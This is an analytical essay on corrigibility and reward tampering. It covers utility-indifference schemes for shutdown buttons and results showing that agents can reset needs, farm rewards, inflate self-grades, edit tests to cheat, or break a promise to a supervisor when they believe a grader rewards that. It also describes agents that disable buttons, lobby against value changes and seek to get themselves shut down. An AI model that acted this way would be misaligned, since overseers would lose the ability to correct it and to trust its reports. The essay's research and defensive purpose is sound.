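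### Paying the agent not to care

Utility indifference tries to remove an agent's reason to interfere with a change by compensating it for that change. Soares and colleagues study this method for an agent with a shutdown button and define corrigibility by five criteria. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the problem for a switch that moves an AI from one set of values to another, which is closer to a need signal.

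The compensation is

f = E[value under the old weights, if no change comes] − E[value under the new weights, if it does]

For the robot that adds up its rewards, the compensation is 10 − 8 = 2. If it allows the change, it receives 8 + 2 = 10, the same as if no change had come. Blocking is still worth only 9, so the robot has no reason to block. If going right brought 12 units of charging, the compensation would be −2, and the robot would have no reason to cause the change. The compensation is the same whichever way the robot turns after the change, so it still goes right.

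Soares and colleagues prove that, until the change comes, such an agent behaves exactly as if it never will. Like a change-ignoring agent, it therefore won't give up anything to prepare for the change. Suppose the robot could remove its charging plug, making it slightly lighter and able to deliver 10.1 units instead of 10. After the swap it would be unable to charge, so its value under the new weights would be 0, but the compensation would rise from 2 to 10.1. The robot therefore compares 10.1 with 10 and removes the plug, which makes the supervisor's dial useless. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that writes software for construction machinery. It would not accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, so the design fails their criterion about the agents it builds.

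It also violates the ban on causing the change. In their example, an agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent evaluates each plan using only the cases in which the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases, so the agent values the plan at 10. A robot with this flaw would try to have its dial turned whenever deliveries were going badly.

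Carey and Everitt describe a later version, causal indifference, that fixes much of this. The agent works out how well a plan would do under each setting of the signal if something outside its control chose the setting, then adds the results. Keeping the plug scores 10 + 8 = 18 and removing it scores 10.1 + 0 = 10.1, so the robot keeps it. The coin trick also fails, because a setting imposed from outside is not evidence of how the coin landed. But the agent still has no reason to give its operator the information needed to choose the right setting.

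### Small advantages

Even a well-calculated payment may come too late to affect the agent's choice. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined AI systems that try to learn what a person values. In his simple games, the system has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the person loses 50. This 5% risk lowers the game's average value by 2.5, which makes the average negative because the person can never gain more than 2. A shutdown button that the system can't override solves the problem until the system finds a way around the button altogether.

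Suppose the designers compensate the system when someone presses the button. The system then stays within reach and accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off than the normal route, but it avoids the button if doing so brings a slight gain. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic as a loss, because the system might find another use for the button's parts. In the warehouse, if a side aisle with no radio signal let the robot deliver 10.1 units instead of 10, the robot would always take that aisle and the supervisor could never reach the robot.

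If designers raise the compensating reward to match what the system could gain by avoiding the button, the system does equally well whether or not it avoids it, and the theory doesn't determine what it will do. The designers could have the system ask a person whenever its options tie, but it would then have to ask whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey argues for a small, separate override whose code engineers can verify, together with a slight incentive for the system to keep it. The code that applies an operator's need weights might be simple enough to verify, but the designers would still have to create the incentive to keep it.

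*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) kept the compensation but made the reward function part of the simulated world, so the agent can lose it or rewrite it. Soares and colleagues had treated the agent's utility function as something that nothing in the world could alter. Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for each petrol car to −2. In a given step, the agent can make one fewer car in order to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

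Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press at every level of lobbying power above zero. Changing the fixed reward for electric cars after the press stopped the lobbying only if the reward was exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman therefore had the agent calculate the compensation when the button was pressed. With this change, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, and didn't lobby at any level of lobbying power tested.

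Holtman also proved that, under certain conditions, this agent has a reason to protect the values that take over after the button is pressed, because a future version of itself with different values for that period would do worse by its current reward function. The agent accepts the change its designers planned and tries to preserve the mechanism that carries it out. This is an improvement on simple indifference, but the agent still wouldn't resist an outsider who pressed the button.

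Carey's problem remains in Holtman's agent, which pressed or disabled the button when doing so also raised car production by 1%, but did neither when it lowered production by 1%. Holtman proposes building the button so that interfering with it always uses up substantial resources. The agent also deleted its own compensation rule when offered six extra petrol cars, though not when offered four. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but too large a penalty could make an agent devote substantial resources to guarding against very unlikely threats.

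The agent also failed to prepare for the change. It improved its petrol production line just before the button press and never used the improvement. It wouldn't give up even one car to save the equipment it would need to build electric cars. Holtman fixed this second fault by penalising the agent whenever its prospects under the later values fell below a minimum.

The compensation formula creates a stranger problem because it subtracts what an agent with the new values could achieve. This breaks a rule of thumb in LessWrong's *Utility indifference*, which is never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function. Holtman found that the agent could exploit the subtraction by building a device that would sabotage only an agent whose reward function consisted purely of the new values. The device would never affect the real agent, whose reward function also includes the compensation, but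 it would increase that compensation. Holtman worked out a more complex formula that prevents this.

### Fixed priorities

Carey and Everitt propose a more direct approach, in which the agent pursues its task only in ways that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution, the three conditions they identified for human control. But vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the person, and designers who could specify that would have much less need to correct the agent.

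*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces that requirement with separate values that designers could measure or learn. The paper first proves that no single stream of reward can guarantee all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. It can also shut down, after which it receives no reward, and it can reach disasters that its reward function counts as good. The rewiring part of this argument applies to agents that add up whatever reward they receive. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function would have no reason to seek the constant.

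The proposed agent has five values in a fixed order of priority:

1. **Deference:** it waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. **Switch access:** it keeps the off switch working.
3. **Truthfulness:** it makes only true statements.
4. **Low impact:** it avoids actions that would change how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task:** it does its ordinary job, whose value has an upper and lower limit.

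Each value has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that gains on lower-ranked values can't outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. If the task score can range from −10 to 10 and any irreversible act incurs the full impact penalty of 1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 2 × 43 = 86. The agent could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from low impact and 20 from the task, a total of 85, so it always waits for approval. A warehouse robot built this way would ask for approval at every junction, which would take up a lot of a supervisor's time.

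When the agent must learn these values, the chance of a violation in a single step is at most a constant times its errors in learning and planning. The weights above leave very small margins, so an overall error of 0.1 would allow a failure rate of up to 23%. Wider margins would lower this limit if the errors stayed the same.

Nayebi also proves a version for agents that act over many steps and can create other agents, but it offers little assurance about agents that plan far ahead. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task value, where γ is the discount factor. The low-impact margin is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one step away must then count for less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. Even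 with γ at 0.1, the limit on the chance of failure is 111 times higher over three steps than over one.

The proofs assume that nobody alters the weights. If someone lowered the weight on deference from 43 to 20, the penalty for acting without approval would be only 40, and the agent could find cases where doing so was worthwhile. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

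This design gets its guarantees by giving up the adjustability that makes a need signal attractive. A designer could still put need weights for delivery and charging inside the fifth value, as long as the task's total stayed within its limits. A supervisor could then use the dial to send the robot left or right, but no setting would make it worthwhile for the robot to act without approval.

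## Do trained agents reset their needs instead of meeting them?

In experiments by Metoyer, agents that could reset their needs almost never learned their task, although solving it would have earned them more reward. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which suggests they hadn't worked out a clever way to cheat. Some language models have come closer to deliberately pursuing reward, but researchers disagree about whether training by reward generally has this effect.

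### Two tasks and a reset action

In Metoyer's first task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In the second, KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. It earns a reward of up to 1 for solving the task, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes.

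The agent also receives homeostatic reward from its three needs, which grow a little at every step. Picking up an object or opening a door completely relieves the matching need, while each new view lowers the need for new views by 0.1. One of the seven actions normally does nothing in these tasks, but for some agents Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero.

The agents learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each of four DoorKey settings. The settings differed in whether the needs grew by 1/160 or 1/40 per step, and in whether training used normalisation, a common technique that rescales how much better or worse than expected each action was. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

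| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, 2 of 80 agents solved the task with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it.

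### Solving the task paid more

An agent can't earn unlimited reward by pressing the reset over and over. Let D_t be the drive at step t, so that the homeostatic reward for that step is D_t − D_{t+1}. Over an episode of T steps with discount factor γ, the total is

G = (D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + … + γ^(T−1)(D_{T−1} − D_T)

Each D between the first and the last appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, discounted by one more step, with a plus sign. The last one, D_T, appears only once, with a minus sign. Collecting these terms gives

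G = D_0 − (1 − γ)D_1 − γ(1 − γ)D_2 − … − γ^(T−1)D_T

The drive is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and γ is at most 1. Therefore, no term after D_0 can raise the total, and G can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. A reset makes the next D zero, which the formula already allows, so the limit still holds.

Pressing again gains the agent little because it loses reward whenever its needs grow. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them for ten steps after a reset. Each need reaches 0.0625, and the drive reaches about 0.012. The agent loses about 0.012 in reward over those steps, and the next press only restores that amount.

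An agent that fails the task gets no task reward, so it can't earn more than 0.75 in total. The best policy therefore solves the task whenever solving it can earn more than that. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution, adding a reset at the start and sometimes another just before the end, and calculating the reward. In every layout, the best of these plans earned at least 1.46, almost twice the limit for an agent that fails.

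The comparison was closer when needs grew very fast. At 1/20 per step, a rate Metoyer used only for agents trained without the reset, the shortest DoorKey solution earned 0.75 or less in 35 of the 200 layouts. A solution that also dropped the key and picked it up once more on the way earned more than 0.75 in every layout.

Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. But most agents without the reset action solved the task with the same partial view, so limited sight alone can't explain the failures.

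The reset was worth very little to an agent that could solve the task. In a simplified version of DoorKey, using it raised the best possible total by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew fast. The theory of tampering incentives predicts what an agent would do if it found the best policy, which here would have been to press the reset once or twice and then solve the task. The agents didn't learn to do this.

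### What the agents did instead

Metoyer measured each policy's randomness by its entropy, which can be at most about 1.95 with seven actions. In the four DoorKey settings, the typical agent with the reset action ended training with an entropy between 1.84 and 1.94. These agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit.

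The agents didn't press the reset especially often. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it on 6% of steps with normalisation and 10% without. When needs grew fast, they pressed it on 27% with normalisation and 19% without. Their needs stayed low, and they typically earned between 0.69 and 0.72, close to the limit of 0.75 but less than half of what they would have earned by solving the task.

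Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the reset made random behaviour too rewarding. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which may be enough to collect most of the available homeostatic reward. The agent gets frequent small rewards for well-timed presses and rarely reaches the goal, so it may learn about the presses and neglect the goal.

The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it but failed to learn the task, only 7 had begun to succeed regularly before getting worse. Most had apparently reached the goal by luck and never learned to do it again.

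A better learner might find the best policy, press the reset once or twice and do its job. A designer who cared only about the task could accept that. But it would be a serious problem for an operator who used the needs to redirect the agent, because each press would erase whatever the operator had set.

### Charging for each reset

A need signal that the agent can reset may be worse than no need signal at all. When Metoyer trained DoorKey agents on the task reward alone, with normalisation, 11 of 20 solved the task. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1 of 20. Without normalisation, no agent learned the task from the task reward alone, so we can't tell from those runs whether a resettable signal is worse than none.

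The cure was simple in this case. Metoyer subtracted a small cost from the agent's reward every time it pressed the reset.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

Ignoring discounting, a random agent that pressed 91 times would lose 0.91 per episode with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and 9.1 with a penalty of 0.1. Homeostatic reward can add at most 0.75. The higher penalty may have worked so much better because it made random pressing lose far more than that reward could make up.

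In the simplified DoorKey, the best policy no longer includes pressing once the cost exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer didn't test any costs between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained agents change at the same point. A cost of 0.1 also slowed learning. Averaged over all of training, agents succeeded 60% of the time at that cost, compared with 82% at a cost of 1 and 90% with no reset action.

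Metoyer subtracted the penalty from the task reward, so an agent couldn't cancel it by resetting its needs. The program also detected every press. But a warehouse robot might be able to change its battery reading through a software bug, a loose wire or a direct write to memory, and its designers could penalize only the methods they could detect. If they could detect a method reliably, they might prefer to block it.

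### Picking up the key again and again

Nine of the DoorKey agents without the reset action also failed, all in the setting with fast-growing needs and normalisation. Metoyer classed all nine as farming, meaning they kept repeating an event that relieved a need, such as picking up the key.

Farming became more common as needs grew faster. With normalisation, it occurred in none of 20 agents when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Farming was also a poor strategy. The farming agents that Metoyer examined, whose needs grew by 1/20 per step, relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. Their homeostatic reward was between −1.3 and −1.5 per episode.

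Without normalisation, no agent with homeostatic reward farmed DoorKey. But when Metoyer replaced that reward with a fixed bonus for every event, all 20 agents farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. The limit on homeostatic reward seems to have prevented this kind of exploitation, though it didn't prevent the reset. This gives some support to the argument for goals that can be satisfied.

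In KeyCorridor, agents with the fastest-growing needs for a time picked up the key up to 28 times per episode, then stopped and solved the task. Metoyer had expected 12 of these 20 agents to farm, but none did.

### How far do these results reach?

Metoyer wrote down the predictions for each round before training began, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were wrong. One was a formula for how often agents would farm. Another was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they find the goal. If that were true, starting agents in the same room as the goal early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

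Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast as those whose needs did, although Metoyer had also expected regrowing needs to speed up learning by making the agent hurry. The need signal helped mainly by rewarding the agent for getting the key and opening the door, which Metoyer had picked because they were useful steps. With only the need for new views, at most 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey, compared with 17 of 20 with a standard bonus for unfamiliar views.

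These mistaken forecasts should make designers cautious, since it was hard to predict how needs would affect behaviour even in a tiny grid world. The experiments also show that limiting an agent's homeostatic reward doesn't ensure that it will learn its task. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and Metoyer found the failure in two tasks.

These experiments can't show how common the failure would be elsewhere. Metoyer used one learning method and, apart from normalisation, almost the same training settings throughout. One of those settings gives agents a small bonus for varied behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents behave almost randomly. The reset was also available from the first step, while a real robot might have to discover how to alter its gauge. These small networks couldn't reason about what the reset was for, but a more capable agent might.

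### Language models that grade their own work

Letting language models set their own reward is a related test. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, a model graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and that grade became its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. In a third, it gave no grade and received the outside reward.

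When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its score on the outside measure was only about 0.05. The score was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect. Letting the grades set the reward increased this to about 0.92, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the overrating.

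The inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers, at about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral got 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its own grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit its reward at the same time.

Africa and Ting also prove that cheating is the best policy when one action always brings the maximum reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r, which is below 1. Cheating at every step gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Doing honest work once and cheating from then on gives at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r, so a step of honest work always reduces the total. Metoyer's reset doesn't meet these conditions, because a second press restores only what the agent has lost since the first. The self-grading models were therefore moving towards the best policy for their reward, while Metoyer's agents were failing to find theirs.

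Neither experiment requires an agent to understand that it is cheating. The language models graded themselves in every answer, so training could raise the grade directly. Africa and Ting recommend keeping a model's self-evaluation separate from its reward, much as a robot's designers might use a separate meter to reward charging. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades because people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

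### Does reward training make an agent care about reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward usually doesn't make it seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever in the agent's network led to it, which need not include any thought of reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's ability to notice rubbish and its tendency to put it away. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it could train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away. Turner compares this to people who avoid a drug they know would be intensely rewarding.

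Turner's argument is mainly about methods like PPO, which Metoyer used. But Turner also considers an agent that hits the button by accident early in training, which would make it more likely to press again. Turner suggests keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. Metoyer's agents had a reset within reach from the start and often pressed it by chance, so their failure is consistent with Turner's argument and supports this advice.

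Even if Turner is right, an operator could still have trouble. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the argument, remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button to stop people changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A change-anticipating agent has the same motive. A robot that cared only about deliveries wouldn't want reward for its own sake, but it might still lock its dial to protect those deliveries.

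It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour what an agent has learned to pursue. A robot that pursues a charged battery and one that pursues a gauge reading of "full" will act identically while the gauge is accurate and neither can tamper with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test for a similar difference in language models. It tested whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores their work, or the people whose wishes the grader is supposed to represent.

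Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If each copy does what it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that the leadership wanted the same thing.

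The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more sensitive to instructions in general.

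The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing its task.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

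The late version had broken its promise at close to the higher rate even before it saw the invented documents. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on whether it thought the grader would reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, gives a more direct example. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

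Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2.5, where the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2.

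This is good evidence that training by reward can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes is rewarded. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The method is also imperfect, because three of those four tests wrongly suggested a slight preference for the grader when the researchers deliberately trained a model to please users.

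The study also doesn't settle whether these models want reward for its own sake, which Turner doubts. A model that pleased the grader to avoid having its values changed would produce the same test result. The distinction may matter less than it seems for protecting a need signal, because either motive could lead an agent to interfere with the signal.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest when reward-seeking is likely to develop. Under the model's assumptions, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in many kinds of task, whereas a trick for one task may not help with another. The essay grants that an AI can still learn to score well without ever thinking about reward, however long its training lasts. It also describes some of the model's assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments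 to test them.

Reward can also strengthen a trait that it doesn't depend on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, although it did not affect the reward. A trait that the agent never displayed could not spread. An agent that has never tried altering its need signal should likewise get no direct training in doing so, although a model that can reason about rewards might still think of it.

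What a model learns this way may stay hidden in some situations. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. The model tampered with its reward in simulated tests but behaved well where there was no clear grader. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. An operator who tested an agent only where it had no apparent way to affect its need signal could miss the same kind of problem.

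## Would an agent learn to shape its own future needs?

An agent that plans ahead can learn to shape its own future needs. The formula that turns those needs into reward determines whether the agent gains by having more needs or fewer. Planning ahead also lets an agent prepare for a need before it arises, so designers may not want to remove that ability.

### Resetting a need and arranging one

A reset immediately changes the need signal and nothing else. But an agent can also influence its needs through ordinary actions. A person who skips lunch before a wedding dinner will be hungrier at the table, and one who eats a sandwich on the way will be less hungry. Neither has tampered with anything, because their hunger still reflects what they have eaten. Similarly, the warehouse robot could take a long route so that its battery is low when it reaches the charger, or stop at a charger it passes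 so that it won't need one later.

Engineers could stop the robot from resetting its need signal by blocking its access to the memory that stores the signal, but the robot could still choose a route that drains the battery.

### Reward as need weight times outcome

The simplest formula multiplies each outcome by the current need weight. Suppose 5 units of charge are available and the robot's charging weight is 1, so collecting them is worth 5. If the robot can first double the weight for a penalty of 3, it gets 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. It therefore makes itself needier, and would do so for any penalty below 5.

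Keramati and Gutkin note that several earlier models of motivation define reward this way. The formula works well enough for choosing between meals but badly for choosing how hungry to be, because a meal is worth more to a hungry agent and the agent loses no reward while it gets hungry. The well-fed mice that learned to press a lever for artificial hunger when they had food to eat behaved much as this formula predicts.

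### Reward as a fall in drive

Homeostatic reward penalizes a rise in need. Suppose the drive is the square of the need, and the robot starts with a need of 0.5. Relieving it at once earns 0.25. If the robot first lets the need rise to 1, it loses 0.75 and then earns 1, for the same total of 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward counts for only 0.9 and the total falls to 0.15, so the robot has no reason to let the need rise first.

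This protection is weak in a patient agent. The detour costs the robot 1 − γ times the drive it carries in between, which is 0.1 here but only 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99. A small extra payment can outweigh that. Suppose the designers add a bonus b each time the robot relieves a need, to encourage it to use the charger. Starting with no need at all, raising the need to 1 and relieving it then earns

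−1 + γ(1 + b)

This is positive when b is more than about 0.11 with a discount factor of 0.9, or about 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Keramati and Gutkin use a similar bonus to explain overeating. Their simulated agent gets an extra reward T for tasty food, however hungry it is, so it eats past its set point and stays above it. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the food's nutritional content. For example, a bonus of 4 on a meal of 2 units raises it by 1.

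### Counting only relief

If the designers reward relief but ignore rises in need, relieving the need of 0.5 at once still earns 0.25. Letting it rise to 1 carries no penalty, and relieving it a step later earns 0.9. The robot therefore creates needs to relieve them, and can go on doing so forever.

Engineers have seen this fault many times. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent that earned reward for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting reward whenever it moved closer, without ever reaching the goal. A football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. When Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus for each event, they picked up the same key hundreds of times.

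Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential. A potential is a number attached to each situation, like height on a hill, and a reward based on differences takes back on the way up what it gave on the way down. Their version also discounts the second term, which for a drive gives

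r = d(H_t) − γd(H_{t+1})

With this formula, the detour earns (0.25 − 0.9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.25, the same as immediate relief. The robot then has no reason to create a need or to relieve one promptly. Homeostatic reward favours keeping needs low because it leaves out the γ.

A designer can accidentally count only relief when rewarding a robot for recharging. If the robot is rewarded for each unit of charge that passes through a meter, it has no reason to fake a full battery. But if the meter doesn't count the charge that flows out, the robot can earn more reward by draining its battery and refilling it. To prevent this, the designer would have to subtract the outflow at the same rate.

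### Paying for drive at every step

The last formula makes the reward at each step equal to the negative of the drive. A need of 0.5 that the robot never relieves then lowers its reward by 0.25 per step, or 2.5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot would give up as much as 2.5 in reward to eliminate that need permanently, which it could do by fixing the cause or by disconnecting the sensor that reports it.

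The table compares three of the formulas for a robot that starts with a need of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the drive is measured after each step.

| Reward at each step | Relieve the need at once | Raise it to 1, then relieve it | Keep raising and relieving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| Fall in drive, with rises free | 0.25 | 0.90 | 4.74 |
| Minus the drive | 0 | −1 | −5.26 |

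The first and last rows always put plans in the same order, because Keramati and Gutkin's proof shows that

total homeostatic reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

So a homeostatic agent would also gain from having few needs or no longer sensing them, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the gain would be only a tenth as large. This difference matters once the agent also has a task, because the two formulas then weight its needs very differently relative to the task.

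Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a reward of the last kind, with a task:

reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The homeostatic cost measures how far internal variables such as energy or temperature are outside their preferred ranges, and λ sets its weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that this cost may keep task success from compensating for severe internal instability. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that, since a large enough task reward outweighs any finite cost.

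Using minus the drive as the reward creates a further problem, because that reward is never positive. If the robot has a need it can't relieve, it avoids a penalty of 2.5 by being shut down, so it has an incentive to get itself shut down. Doing so would break the rule that a corrigible agent must not cause its own correction. Under homeostatic reward, this robot gets 0 whether it is shut down or keeps running, so it has no such incentive.

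Practical evidence also favours homeostatic reward. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several definitions of reward from earlier studies in agents that used deep reinforcement learning to control their own movements. The agents did best when reward was the difference in drive.

### Acting before a need arises

Animals often act to prevent a need they don't yet have, which is called anticipatory regulation. They eat before they are short of energy and shiver at a signal that cold is coming.

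Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the rats' temperature fell well below normal. Over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

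A homeostatic agent would learn to shape its future needs because doing so can lower its total drive over time. Suppose its drive is the squared distance between its temperature and the set point. Its temperature is at the set point, and a cue signals a drop of 2 degrees at the next step. If the agent does nothing, its drive is 0 now and 4 afterwards. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, its drive is 1 now and 1 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 3.6 if it waits and 1.9 if it prepares. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to accept a small need now to avoid a larger one later.

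Needs can also depend on one another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, in which the body moves away from its best temperature to help fight an infection. The temperature error grows for a while, but the total error over the illness is smaller.

This makes an agent harder to supervise. An operator who sees a robot let one of its needs rise can't tell from that alone whether the robot is preparing for something or creating the need so that it can gain from relieving it. The operator would have to check whether the robot's drive is lower in the long run.

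Preparation also depends on the reward formula. An agent rewarded only for relief gains nothing by preventing a need, and may do better by getting cold and then warming up. Homeostatic reward and a reward equal to minus the drive both make prevention worthwhile. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents minimized their needs and the effort of moving, and they planned ahead when resources were sparse. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes an agent with homeostasis as its aim that learned to find food, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters in the game Crafter.

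### By which values should we judge a change of values?

If an agent's actions change its need weights, it may judge the change differently under the old weights than under the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change.

Their model replaces the single reward function of a standard reinforcement learning problem with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ. For an agent with a need signal, we can read θ as its need weights. Including θ in the state, which is possible with a need signal, doesn't settle which reward function we should use to evaluate each step.

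In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. The system should never show him this material by his original values but should always show it by his new ones, so no way of behaving is best by both.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the values that judge what the system does.

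| Name | Values that judge each step | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
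| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the system | The system can't help the person to develop better values, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
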